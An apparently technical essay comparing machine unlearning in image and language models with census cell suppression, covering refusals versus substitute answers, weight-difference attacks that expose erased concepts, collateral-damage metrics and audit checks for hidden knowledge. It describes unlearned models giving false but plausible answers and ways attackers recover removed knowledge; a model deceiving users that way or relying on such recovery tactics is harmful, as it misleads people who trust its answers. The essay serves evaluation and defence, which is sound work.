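The Commerce Department's ban on noise, which took effect in June 2026, covers all of these random methods. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (The Census Project, 2026) reports that Bureau leaders interpret the ban as including swapping and formally private methods. Controlled tabular adjustment need not be random, but it seems to be excluded too, because the Census Bureau wrote in August that it will rely solely on coarsening and suppression. The Bureau calls the order a positive shift and cites concerns that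 noise made statistics less accurate and trustworthy. It plans to publish trial data for the 2030 Census in mid-2027 and to finish converting the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, by 2029. A post shared by Census State Data Centers (2026) describes the October 29 estimates as that survey's first release under the new policy. On December 4, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward releasing the survey's five-year estimates in January 2027.

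Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, object that the order moves practice back toward the standards of the 1980 Census, which the Bureau had called insufficient after simulating attacks on them. The order is also too simple in treating noise as incompatible with accurate information. Users can allow for noise in their calculations if the agency announces how much it added, but they have no figure to work with when a cell is marked D.

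### Refusals, substitutes and gibberish

A refusal or "I don't know" is the closest a model can come to a D, the mark for a withheld cell in a census table. A false but plausible answer is like an adjusted cell. Scrambling the model's internal activity, as RMU does, only loosely resembles adding noise, because a 9 changed to 9.9 is still close to the true value, while scrambled activity often produces gibberish.

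*OBLIVIATE* (2025) includes a harmless example of a substitute. After unlearning, a model had to complete a sentence about the gift that freed Dobby, the house-elf in Harry Potter. In the novels the gift is a sock, but the model wrote that it was "a large sum of money from a wealthy donor". A reader who didn't know the story would have no reason to doubt this.

Substitute answers can be dangerous when people act on them. Suppose a developer removes the knowledge that two household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the model then tells users that mixing them does nothing. If the model refused to answer, users would at least know to check the label. A census agency can limit how much it changes a cell's value, but a substitute answer can be wrong by any amount. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) concludes that invented substitutes mislead users more than openly admitting uncertainty does.

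Substitution does less harm in image models. If someone asks for children drinking wine and gets children drinking juice, the picture isn't a factual claim about the world, and the user can usually see that it differs from what they asked for.

*Unlearners Can Lie* found that training a model on forgotten questions paired with the reply "I don't know" mostly teaches it to associate certain wordings with that reply. When the question changes, the model often stops refusing. To test whether a model is really expressing ignorance, the paper adds "I don't know" to the options of a multiple-choice question, then replaces that option with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California". A model that is expressing ignorance should often choose "I don't know" and rarely choose the irrelevant sentence.

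Refusals can also spread to harmless questions. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to answer "No idea" on certain historical topics, then asked 400 questions about neighboring topics in ten wordings each. The exact phrase never appeared in the 4,000 answers, but 4.2 percent were other refusals or broken repetitions. The rate was 0.5 percent for space missions and 9 percent for subjects close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland, so the average understates the effect on some topics.

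For models that write out their reasoning, the developer has to replace the reasoning as well as the answer. *R-TOFU* (2025) compared several ways to do this, using a score that combines forgetting with the model's remaining usefulness. Training the model on reasoning that leads gradually to uncertainty scored 0.60 on average, against 0.48 for a flat refusal inside the reasoning. However, the reasoning that leads to uncertainty is itself a kind of substitute, because the developer wrote it to reach a conclusion chosen in advance.

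The choice of replacement also doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone. When an agency prints a D, the number is not in the table, but a model that refuses may still contain the answer. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) warns that a developer who checks only whether the right answer has disappeared may end up with a model that makes things up or one that refuses to answer but still has the knowledge. In the second case, "I don't know" is false, and "I can't help with that" would be more honest. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) found that the knowledge was easier to extract after refusal-based methods than after methods based on preference training, the family that includes NPO.

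*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that training a model to refuse shouldn't count as unlearning. By its standard, the model should respond as if it had been retrained without the forgotten data. A retrained model might answer partly, answer from related material, or fail in some other way without a stock refusal. This is a poor standard for dangerous combinations, since the retrained model might make up an answer or work out the real one.

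| Replacement | Honesty to users | Usefulness | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or "I don't know" | Good, if the wording is true | Users know to look elsewhere, but may meet refusals on nearby topics | Shows where the gap is, and may cover knowledge that is still there |
| Substitute answer | Poor | Reads well, but harms anyone who relies on it | Hides the gap until someone checks the answer |
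| Scrambled activity | Users can see that something is wrong, but not why | None on the removed topic, and sometimes little on nearby ones | Gibberish shows where the gap is |

For text, it is usually best to remove the content and have the model plainly refuse requests for it. A substitute answer hides the gap mainly from honest users, because someone determined to find the information will compare several sources and notice a confident claim that contradicts all the others.

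### What a gap reveals

Readers who see a D in a table can infer that at least one of the hidden cells around it is sensitive, often because one or two companies dominate that cell. A refusal is similarly informative, because a user can ask about neighboring topics and note where the refusals begin. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can give away a private value in its prompt by avoiding it.

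Anyone who has the weights can find a gap without querying the model. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a publisher that takes a public image model, erases some concepts without saying which, and releases the result. Their program, TRACER, compares the original and released weights.

For each layer, subtracting the old weights from the new gives a grid of changes, Δ*W*. The product Δ*W*ᵀΔ*W* records which inputs the edit affects and how strongly. After some rescaling, TRACER adds these products together to form a footprint *G*. It then runs a long list of ordinary words through the model to see what input each one produces at the edited layers. For a set of words *S*, it calculates the share of the footprint that they explain,

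φ(*S*) = tr(*P*ₛ*GP*ₛ) / tr(*G*),

where *P*ₛ keeps only the directions those words use, and tr adds up the numbers on a grid's diagonal. TRACER picks the word that explains the most, then the word that explains most of what is left, and so on. Once the remaining words no longer stand out from one another, it concludes that it has found all the erased concepts.

In the main test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model, Deng and colleagues tried twelve erasure methods, some with as many as 20 concepts erased at once. For every method and number of concepts in that test, TRACER identified the exact set of erased concepts at least 94 percent of the time, and it took seconds. A slower approach is to compare pictures generated by the original and edited models, but erasing one concept also damages others, so the pictures also differ for concepts that weren't deliberately erased. When a method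 called ESD had erased five concepts, this approach found only 16 percent of them, even though Deng and colleagues gave it the number of erased concepts.

Those tests covered single concepts, not combinations. The invented three-input layer from the previous section suggests that a precise removal of a combination could be easy to identify. That edit changed only the third weight, from 4 to −5, so its footprint lies entirely on the third input. The keys for children, (1, 0, 0), and wine, (0, 1, 0), explain none of the footprint, while the key for children with wine, (1, 1, 1), explains a third. A clumsier edit that also damaged the two parts would have left a more confusing footprint. The developer wants to leave the parts untouched, but doing so also makes the target easier to spot. The attacker would have to search more candidates, since 10,000 words make about 50 million pairs, but could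 start with pairs that sound dangerous.

Removing supporting facts hides the sensitive item less well than complementary suppression does. In a rectangle of four Ds, any of the four could be the sensitive one, whereas supporting facts all lie on paths to the same target. In the Weasley example, someone who discovers that a model has lost the links from Ginny to both Arthur and Molly will suspect that the target concerns Ginny's family.

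TRACER needs the weights from before the removal and a word list that includes the erased concepts. A developer can therefore defeat it by never releasing the earlier version, or by filtering the training data so that no earlier version exists. There appears to be no published equivalent that names what a language model has unlearned. But the idea is not specific to pictures, so a developer should assume that releasing both versions of a language model is also risky.

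### What a guarantee would require

Developers can train a model with differential privacy by limiting how much each training example can change the weights and adding noise to every adjustment. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model trained this way. The noise seems to make models less accurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of texts by VaultGemma and by Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5 percent and Gemma 50.4 percent. The two models differ in other ways, so the noise may not explain the whole gap.

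Even a perfect version of this guarantee would not remove a dangerous combination, because it limits only what any one record contributes. If *k* records contain the same information, the factor *e*^ε becomes *e*^(*k*ε). With ε at 0.1 and a hundred documents, the factor rises from 1.105 to about 22,000, which offers no protection. Under differential privacy, a chemical reaction that appears in a hundred textbooks counts as general knowledge, which the method is designed to preserve.

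A developer could try to fix this by changing the guarantee to require that the unlearned model behave almost exactly like one trained on *D*′, the training data without any of the documents that explain the combination, however many there are. The developer would have to find all those documents, including the ones that only hint at the combination. A model trained on *D*′ might also still work out the combination from its parts. Hawes and colleagues don't count inferences from general knowledge as disclosures, but inferring a dangerous combination does as much harm as remembering it.

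A suitable guarantee would therefore have to concern what users can do, whatever the source of the model's answer. It could build on the added-value test, which compares people's success rates with the model's help (*s*₁) and without it (*s*₀). The developer would have to show that

*s*₁ − *s*₀ ≤ δ

for some small δ and for every way of using the model within stated limits. The limits would cover how many questions a user may ask, what the user already knows, which other tools they have, and whether they can change the weights.

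Nobody can prove this for a large model today, because a model has no equivalent of the equations that let an agency prove the limits on a hidden cell's value. A developer can measure *s*₁ for the users and strategies it has tried, which gives an estimate but no upper limit.

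## Measuring damage to the knowledge that should remain

The removal will also have changed some of the surrounding knowledge, whatever the developer puts in the gap. Hiding data in statistical tables causes the same kind of loss, but Cox observed in *Towards a Quality Assessment of Disclosure-Limited Statistical Data* that statisticians had spent four decades refining ways to hide data, with virtually no effort to assess the effect on the quality of the published figures. Agencies now have several measures of this loss, and each misses some damage that another detects.

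### How agencies measure information loss

Suppose the agency protects the 9 in the worked table by also hiding the 25, the 18 and the 12. It has then hidden four of the nine inner cells, and 64 of the table's total value of 170, or 38 percent. These figures are easy to calculate, but they don't measure how much readers can still tell about the hidden numbers. The agency needs the feasibility intervals for that, and here each of the four numbers could lie anywhere in a range 27 wide. That uncertainty protects the 9, but it counts as damage for the 25, which needed no protection of its own.

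An agency can also compare the published table with the original. If *T*₀(*c*) is the true value of cell *c*, *T*₁(*c*) the published value and *n* the number of cells, the average absolute deviation, one of several measures in SDCTools, is

AD = (1/*n*) · Σ |*T*₁(*c*) − *T*₀(*c*)|.

In the previous section, controlled tabular adjustment protected the 9 by changing four numbers by 4 each, so AD is 16/9, or about 1.8. A gap in a table has no published value to put into the formula, so the agency has to guess what readers will do. SDCTools' *Frequency tables*, another chapter of the same handbook, suggests that a naive user might fill the gaps with zeros, and a more sophisticated one might average the missing total across them or calculate the intervals.

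| What the reader puts in the four gaps | Average error per cell |
|---|---|
| Zeros | 7.1 |
| A quarter of the missing 64 in each | 2.4 |
| The middle of each feasibility interval | 2.0 |

The measured damage from the same suppressed table is therefore more than three times as large for a careless reader as for a careful one. Other versions of the measure divide each change by the original value, so a change of 4 counts for more in the cell containing 9 than in the one containing 25.

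A table can keep all its totals and still mislead an analyst. The adjustment leaves the mean of the nine cells at 18.9, but if the table shows counts of people, it lowers Cramér's V, a standard measure of how strongly the row and column categories are associated, from 0.31 to 0.26. The measure ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible). Agencies check associations, variances and rankings because many users care more about patterns than about single numbers.

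These are mostly global measures, which summarize a whole table. SDCTools contrasts them with local measures, which indicate how reliable a particular number is. Most published scores for unlearned models are global.

### Same row, same column, or neither

The test that Nie and colleagues used for CoGFD, with 20 objects as rows and 50 painting styles as columns, is a convenient example. If a developer removes cats in sketch style, the 999 remaining cells fall into three groups:

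- **same row:** cats in the 49 other styles;
- **same column:** the 19 other objects in sketch style;
- **distant:** the 931 cells that share neither the object nor the style.

For each group *G*, the developer can calculate the average drop in accuracy,

*D*(*G*) = (1/|*G*|) · Σ (*a*₀(*c*) − *a*₁(*c*)),

where *a*₀(*c*) and *a*₁(*c*) are the model's accuracy on cell *c* before and after the removal.

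The groups need separate averages because they differ so much in size. If the model could no longer draw anything in sketch style, its average over all 999 cells would fall by less than 2 points. Even if it could no longer draw a cat in any style, the average would fall by less than 5. Choosing test cells at random doesn't help, since 93 percent of all cells are distant. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasing concepts from image models, points out that earlier work typically tested retention on random objects unrelated to the target.

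The row average is misleading if it includes the removed cell. Before the removal, the model scores 98.8 percent on each of the 50 cat cells. If the developer removes one style perfectly and damages nothing else, the average over all 50 falls to 98.8 × 49/50 = 96.8 percent. A method that removed nothing would score higher, at 98.8 percent. The other 49 cells would have to average 100.8 percent, which is impossible, to bring the row average back to 98.8.

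Removing more cells makes the error larger. With 30 of 51 styles removed perfectly, a row average of 98.8 would fall to 40.7. The developer therefore has to leave the removed cells out of the margin both before and after removal. The census differs because its published total includes the hidden cell, and the agency wants to keep it there.

### A worked case: Domain Manifold Unlearning

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concepts Erasing*, avoid this trap in testing Domain Manifold Unlearning (DMU), a method that stops an image model from drawing an object in certain styles. While the model processes a picture *x*, DMU reads a list of 1,280 numbers from the model's middle layers and scales the list to length 1. Call the result *f*(*x*). DMU also keeps a running average of these lists for the target object in the styles to keep, and scales that to length 1 as well. Call this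 μ. Training minimizes

*L* = *L*ᵣ + λ · *L*ᵤ.

*L*ᵣ is the ordinary training loss for an image model, applied to everything except the removed combinations. λ sets the strength of the removal. *L*ᵤ is −μ · *f*(*x*) if the picture shows the target object in a retained style, and +μ · *f*(*x*) if it shows the object in a removed style. For example, if the target object is a cat, training pulls cats in the retained styles toward the average cat and pushes cats in the removed styles away from it.

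The main test uses 20 objects and 51 styles, which makes 1,020 cells. Xiao and colleagues removed six styles, including cartoon and Van Gogh, for one object at a time and averaged the results over several objects. They divide the cells into three sets. The negative set is the six removed cells, the positive set is the same object in the other 45 styles, and the anchor set is the 969 cells for the other 19 objects. For the negative set, the score *U* is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier does not recognize the object. For the positive and anchor sets, *P* and *A* are the percentages in which it does. The overall score is the harmonic average,

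HA = 3 / (1/*U* + 1/*P* + 1/*A*),

which is low whenever any of its parts is low.

| Method | Removed (*U*) | Same row (*P*) | Other objects (*A*) | Harmonic average | Plain average of all retained cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 97.78 | 1.13 | 97.73 | 3.31 | 93.4 |
| UCE | 82.33 | 57.03 | 48.01 | 59.39 | 48.4 |
| SSDA | 41.47 | 86.93 | 89.27 | 64.08 | 89.2 |
| DMU | 87.07 | 89.36 | 85.63 | 87.33 | 85.8 |

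Gradient ascent removed the six cells by destroying their row. The model could hardly draw the object in any style, yet its three scores still have a plain mean of 65.5. The last column is even more misleading. It combines the two columns before the harmonic average, weighting every retained cell equally. Gradient ascent ranks first there with 93.4 percent, well ahead of DMU, because only 45 of the 1,014 retained cells are in the ruined row.

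A variation on DMU shows the same effect. Removing the term that pulls the retained styles together lowered the row's score from 89.36 to 38.15 but raised the score for other objects from 85.63 to 89.89. The plain average over all retained cells would have risen from 85.8 to 87.6.

The harmonic average can also hide damage to cells that share a column with a removed cell, because the anchor set mixes them with more distant ones. Of its 969 cells, 114 show other objects in the six removed styles and so share a column with a removed cell, while the other 855 are distant. If the distant cells all scored 97 percent and the same-column cells all scored zero, *A* would be 85.6, DMU's actual score. This extreme is unlikely, but the score doesn't rule it out. On a separate measure, the right style appeared in 95 percent of retained pictures, but that doesn't show whether the right object did.

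Measuring damage also requires the original model's scores. On SDXL, a larger image model, DMU scored 89.78 for other objects, but the model had scored 89.68 before the removal, so the gap of about ten points from a perfect score was already there. The main comparison, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, omits the original model. Gradient ascent scored 97.73 in that comparison, which suggests that the original model scored at least about that well, so most of DMU's shortfall on other objects is probably real damage.

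### What picture-quality scores miss

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 17 versions of existing methods, then tested the models on harmless prompts. One prompt, "a green banana and a brown dog", requires the model to draw two objects and give each the right color. They also rewrote 200 of the prompts used to test the removal, for example changing "a naked man" to "a man". These rewritten prompts are the harmless prompts closest to the removed content.

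The table shows some of the results, with scores from 0 to 1 in the middle columns. FID, a common measure of picture quality, compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, and a lower FID is better.

| Method | Nudity removed | Colors | Two objects | Placement | Rewritten prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.357 | 0.351 | 0.117 | 0.273 | 17.9 |
| SPM | 59% | 0.345 | 0.323 | 0.125 | 0.265 | 18.0 |
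| UCE | 93.5% | 0.351 | 0.268 | 0.092 | 0.268 | 18.2 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.351 | 0.343 | 0.080 | 0.233 | 18.3 |
| ADV | 100% | 0.171 | 0.199 | 0.052 | 0.097 | 18.5 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 73.1 |

Any test would show that EraseDiff had wrecked the model. ADV is more worrying because its damage is easier to miss. Its FID is close to the original model's, and it drew single objects slightly better than before, but it lost about half its ability to assign colors and more than 40 percent of its ability to draw two objects together.

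Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that strong removal tends to damage composition. This fits most of the methods they tested but not ACE, which removed nearly all the nudity and had the same average score as the original model across eight kinds of composition. ACE's score for placing objects fell 31 percent, but gains on textures and shapes offset the drop. The original model was already poor at placement, so large percentage drops there can reflect small differences.

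These results matter especially for combinations, because a method that stops a model from joining two particular concepts may weaken its ability to join concepts in general. Testing each concept alone would not reveal this. A better prompt for the wine example is a wedding where the adults drink wine and the children drink juice, which includes both concepts but not the removed combination. *RA²* (2026) describes a similar failure in language models, which can answer ordinary questions after unlearning but become unstable when a harmless question mentions something close to the removed subject.

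Saha and colleagues tested this kind of neighbor more systematically. They wrote 5,056 prompts by describing 79 everyday objects in 64 ways each, varying size, color and material, as in "a small red wooden car". They tried six erasure methods and generated four pictures per prompt. On prompts the models should still have handled, accuracy fell from 92 percent to between 53 and 67 percent, depending on the method. The damage was greatest for prompts close to the target. After erasing "blue couch", for example, the models could not draw a blue chair, which shares its column.

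Attributes of the erased object also appeared more often on other objects. After "couch" was erased, one model produced two blue potted plants for the prompt "a blue couch and a potted plant". In prompts of this kind, the second object took on the first one's attribute 35 percent of the time before erasure and 52 to 61 percent afterward. A test that only checked for a potted plant would have counted the blue ones as correct.

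SPM was the worst of the six methods at preserving other prompts, although it was among the least damaging in the study of nudity removal. The studies removed different concepts and scored the pictures differently, so a developer shouldn't assume that a method safe for one target will be safe for another.

Accuracy can also stay high while the pictures become more alike. *TILDE* (2026) warns that some erasure methods leave a model producing mostly a narrow range of acceptable pictures, much like a table whose means are right but whose variance has shrunk. A developer can check for this by measuring how much pictures from the same prompt differ.

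### Knowledge holes in language models

Unlearned language models have similar gaps. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) defines a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the removed text would not have helped answer it.

To find holes in the model's remaining knowledge near the removed text, researchers had a language model write harmless questions around the text's keywords. If the text explained how to mix something dangerous, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. To find holes farther from the removed text, they trained another model to write questions, and rewarded it most when the question was valid and the unlearned model answered with gibberish. A third model then graded the answers from 1 to 10.

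| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average grade, nearby questions | Nearby answers graded 1 | Answers graded 1 in the search for holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5% → 57.4% | 7.8 → 4.5 | 46% | 99% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain penalty | 53.5% → 51.6% | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75% | 89% |
| NPO with a retain set | 53.5% → 53.6% | 7.3 → 3.7 | 32% | 82% |

Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, barely reflected the damage. The model unlearned with RMU could not give a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to other sciences. The search selected questions because the model failed on them, so the figures in the last column show only that a program can find such questions, not how often the model fails in ordinary use. The results for nearby questions are better evidence of typical damage, because Ko and colleagues wrote those questions without looking at the unlearned models'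 answers.

The holes were hard to fill. After unlearning with another method, LLMU, Ko and colleagues trained the model further to answer the questions it had failed. In one version, its average grade on nearby questions rose from 3.5 to 7.2, but the share of harmful answers to the original dangerous requests rose from zero to 90 percent. They also added the failed questions to the retain set and unlearned again from the start. Over three rounds, the share of answers to nearby questions that got the lowest grade went from 38.5 percent to 8, then 65, then 28. A developer who repairs a model therefore has to measure all the damage again, with questions that the repair didn't use.

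*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports holes in models that read both text and pictures. The researchers took harmless patterns from the removed material, such as step-by-step instructions, and applied them to topics like gardening. On a 7-billion-weight LLaVA model, RMU slightly raised the score on a general benchmark, from 23.8 to 25.3, but the average grade for these harmless requests fell from 7.2 to 1.5. The researchers' own method, SPAR, kept the grade at 7.1 and blocked every harmful request in the test. On a smaller Qwen model, SPAR also preserved the harmless answers, but the success rate of harmful requests rose from 17 to 80 percent, which a test of retained knowledge alone would have missed.

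Damage also reaches unrelated subjects. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each from ten topics on Wikipedia, and unlearned each set separately. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, perplexity rose by a factor of 5.2 on the forget sets, 3.8 on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 on other topics. For some passages, the increase was far larger than these averages.

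They also gave the model multiple-choice questions about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget sets, 3.6 points on the same topic and 2.9 points on other topics. The model still answered 52 percent of the questions about the forget sets correctly, down from 61, so it lost little of the knowledge it was supposed to lose, and it also lost some that it should have kept. To compare methods that remove different amounts, Su and colleagues divide the logarithm of the increase in perplexity on retained text by the logarithm of the increase on the forget set. The ratio is 0 if there is no collateral damage and 1 if the damage is as severe as the removal. For the averages above, it is about 0.8 for the same topic and 0.5 for other topics.

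Su and colleagues could partly predict this ratio before any unlearning, mainly from how similar the forget set was to the retained text. For gradient ascent on Llama, their best predictive model explained 71 percent of the variation in the ratio on a topic it had not been fitted to. Such forecasts can help a developer decide where to test most thoroughly, but they can't replace measurement.

Models that write out their reasoning need a separate test. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every weight-changing method it tested reduced general reasoning ability. One method, R²MU, often left models repeating words like "wait". *REDaCT* (2026) found that models unlearned with R²MU failed to reason coherently on at least 95 percent of prompts about the removed material. Some never reached an answer, which a test of short factual answers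 could easily miss.

### A reporting template

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) separates forgotten, adjacent and general content, which is better than reporting a single average. Evaluating the removal of a combination requires finer categories, because adjacent content can lie in the same row or the same column. The proposed template below uses the wine example.

| Part of the model | What to test | Mean | Worst case |
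|---|---|---|---|
| Removed cell | Children drinking wine | Share of pictures that still show it | Setting or style with the highest share |
| Equivalent cells | "Minors sipping merlot", "boys drink beer" | Share that still show the theme | Phrase with the highest share |
| Same row | Children with juice, books or bicycles | Drop in accuracy | Activity with the largest drop |
| Same column | Adults drinking wine, bottles on a menu | Drop in accuracy | Scene with the largest drop |
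| Distant cells | Dogs on a beach | Drop in accuracy | Subject with the largest drop |
| General benchmarks | Picture quality, variety, colors, counting, placement | Change in each score | Category with the largest loss |
| Reasoning, for models that do it | Problems with several steps, on related and unrelated topics | Drop in correct answers | Type of problem with the largest drop, and the share of answers that never finish |

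The wedding prompt belongs to both the row and the column, so the developer should report it under each. Supporting facts that the developer removed on purpose also count as losses, although the nearby-knowledge scores for DUMIC excluded them. If ranking methods requires a single number, a harmonic average of the lines' success percentages is safer than a plain average.

A model's lowest score across many cells is partly bad luck. Xiao and colleagues generated 20 pictures for each cell in the anchor set. If a model's true accuracy were 95 percent in all 969 cells, two or three would still be expected to score 75 percent or less by chance. The developer should therefore generate new pictures for the lowest-scoring cells and report the new scores.

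## Checking that the removal holds

After measuring the damage, a developer still has to check that the dangerous combination is gone. Statistical agencies run a similar check on hidden numbers before they publish a table. The Census Bureau has used audit programs for many years, according to *Cell Suppression and Audit Programs used for Economic Magnitude Data* (2001). These programs work regardless of how the agency chose the suppressions. They check each sensitive cell's feasibility interval, which is the range of values the published table allows for that cell.

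This amounts to a proof, but only against readers who have the audited tables and nothing else. Dandekar (2007), in *Statistical disclosure control of sensitive tabular data by complementary cell suppression*, identifies limits to what agencies can conclude from such audits. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2026), in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, describe the assumed attacker as weak, one who can use linear algebra but has no outside data.

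Webb and colleagues use the example of the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from state records. The Bureau hides about 60 percent of its roughly 3.6 million statistics. But the states own their data and can publish their own tables. Webb and colleagues warn that combining one state's release with the Bureau's could expose hidden figures for a different state, a risk that auditing either release alone would miss.

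A cell can also pass without being protected if the standard doesn't suit it. Webb and colleagues imagine an ice-cream shop with 3 employees and a rule that protects values to within 10 percent. Readers who can place the number between 2.7 and 3.3 know that it is 3.

### What the rules give away

Cox shows that readers can learn more from a safe table if they know the rule behind it. In this example the agency hides all four inner cells, and the 10 is sensitive.

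| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **10** | 5 | 15 |
| Row 2 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 17 | 13 | 30 |

The interval for the 10 runs from 2 to 15. Suppose the 10 belongs to a single company and *p* is 20 percent, so the interval has to reach at least from 8 to 12. The table passes. But a reader who knows *p* also knows that the upper end, 15, must be at least 1.2 times the true value, which therefore can't exceed 12.5. Likewise, the lower end can be at most 0.8 times the true value, which must be at least 2.5. In general, if the interval runs from *l* to *u* and *p* is a decimal,

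*l*/(1 − *p*) ≤ *x* ≤ *u*/(1 + *p*).

Agencies keep *p* secret, but readers may be able to estimate it. Every hidden cell with a single contributor gives an upper limit on *p* of (*u* − *l*)/(*u* + *l*). Here that limit is 13/17, or 76 percent, which is too high to be useful. The smallest limit across thousands of cells and several censuses could be close to the real figure. Cox also describes how to find a lower limit by running a suppression program with trial values of *p* and checking whether it chooses the published pattern.

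Publishing the intervals can be much worse, because the true values may lie exactly in the middle. If the agency assumes that readers already know every cell to within 20 percent, the 5 can change by at most 1 in either direction, and so can the other three cells, because all four have to change together. The published intervals would be 9 to 11, 4 to 6, 6 to 8 and 7 to 9. Readers could even recover the assumed 20 percent, as (6 − 4)/(6 + 4). Cox suggests choosing the assumed limits at random so that the true values are off-center, but this makes some intervals narrower, which brings back the first problem.

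Readers can also use old tables. The 5 beside the sensitive 10 is harmless in itself, so the agency may well have published that cell in earlier years. A reader who can estimate the 5 from those figures can estimate the 10 too.

### Researchers who filled in the gaps

Economists have spent years estimating suppressed figures, mostly because they need complete data. In the 2002 edition of County Business Patterns, the Census Bureau withheld 1.5 million employment figures, about two out of every three, and gave a range for each instead. Isserman and Westervelt (2006), in *1.5 Million Missing Numbers*, used the totals to narrow each range as far as possible, then adjusted their estimates until the figures added up across industries, counties, states and the nation.

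Eckert, Fort and colleagues (2020), in *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns*, used linear programming to fill each gap with a number as close as possible to the middle of its published range, while satisfying all the totals. Some gaps can be filled by subtraction. In 2010, Autauga County in Alabama had 33 workers in farming, forestry and related work, including 27 in logging. The Bureau hid the number for the only other category and published a range of 0 to 19, but subtracting 27 from 33 gives 6. The Bureau had added noise of up to 2 percent to the published figures, so the true number could also be 5 or 7.

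Eckert and colleagues stress that estimates that add up may still be wrong. The Indiana Business Research Center compared its estimates of hidden QCEW employment with state records. InContext's *Filling in the holes* reports that 24 percent of the center's estimates for broad industries were off by more than half, as were around 55 percent of those for narrower industries.

Better results are possible when a series has a long published history. Holan, Toth and colleagues (2008) used six years of public QCEW data in *Bayesian Multiscale Multiple Imputation with Implications to Data Confidentiality*. Here is one year of wages from one of their examples, in dollars, with D marking the hidden figures.

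| | Industry 1 | Industry 2 | Industry 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 49,201 | 197,316 | 153,171 | 399,688 |
| Quarter 2 | D | D | 479,513 | 714,639 |
| Quarter 3 | 54,039 | 233,588 | 400,855 | 688,482 |
| Quarter 4 | D | D | 198,231 | 447,404 |
| Year | 204,177 | 814,266 | 1,231,770 | 2,250,213 |

The four gaps form a rectangle, like the patterns in the worked table. The two missing figures for industry 1 add up to 100,937, so an audit of this table would show only that the second-quarter figure is between 0 and 100,937. But the industry paid about 50,000 in each of the other two quarters, and a sensible reader would guess that it paid about the same in the second quarter.

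Holan and colleagues formalize that guess. They model each industry's wages as a slowly drifting level plus random variation, then simulate the hidden figures thousands of times, always making them add up to the published totals. They estimate the second-quarter figure at 47,043, with a 95 percent chance that the true value is between 19,086 and 75,041. That range is a little over half as wide as the audit's.

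They repeated this on 11 sets of data, and staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared the estimates with the real figures. In three sets, every estimate was within 5 percent of the real figure. In six, at least a fifth of the estimates were within 1 percent. In the least accurate set, two industries had no published figures for the last two years, and only a tenth of the estimates were within 10 percent. Each analysis took a few minutes on a laptop.

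Suppression can therefore fail to protect some companies while hindering honest users. Carpenter, Van Sandt and Loveridge (2022), in *Measurement error in US regional economic data*, compared estimated data sets with unsuppressed federal records. The estimated data made statistical relationships look about 31 percent too weak in comparisons of places at one time, and 50 percent too weak in comparisons that also followed the places over time. More detailed estimates were generally unreliable.

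### Five checks for a model

When a model fails to answer a question, the knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the weights even if that question didn't elicit it. The model may also have lost the stored answer but be able to rebuild it from what remains. Barez and colleagues say that unlearning by further training or simple changes to the weights typically masks abilities without eliminating them. A developer should therefore assume that the knowledge is still there until tests suggest otherwise.

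The table proposes five checks, starting with the cheapest, and gives the result to expect in each case.

| Check | Knowledge gone | Knowledge not voiced | Knowledge rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | No answer | No answer | Sometimes answers, mostly after written reasoning |
| Rewordings | No answer | Sometimes answers | Same as for direct questions |
| Other forms, such as multiple choice | No answer better than guessing | Often answers | Sometimes answers |
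| One part supplied | No answer | Often answers | Often answers, mostly after written reasoning |
| Brief training on harmless text | Still no answer | May start answering | Little change |

If the model correctly answers a direct question, the removal has failed and the audit ends. A refusal or a wrong answer is only weak evidence that the removal worked, so the developer should also record the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Even if that answer appears only once in fifty attempts, a user can get it by asking repeatedly.

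Testing with reworded questions shows whether the removal depends on particular wording. For example, a model trained to reply "I don't know" to a question may answer it when it is phrased differently. People who didn't help write the training examples should write the new versions, or the test may miss the same phrasings that the training missed.

### The same fact in another form

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested whether removal carries over from one kind of question to another. They had models unlearn facts about 200 famous people, such as the year Stephen King was born. They then asked for those facts using direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions, and questions whose answers the model had to spell out one character at a time.

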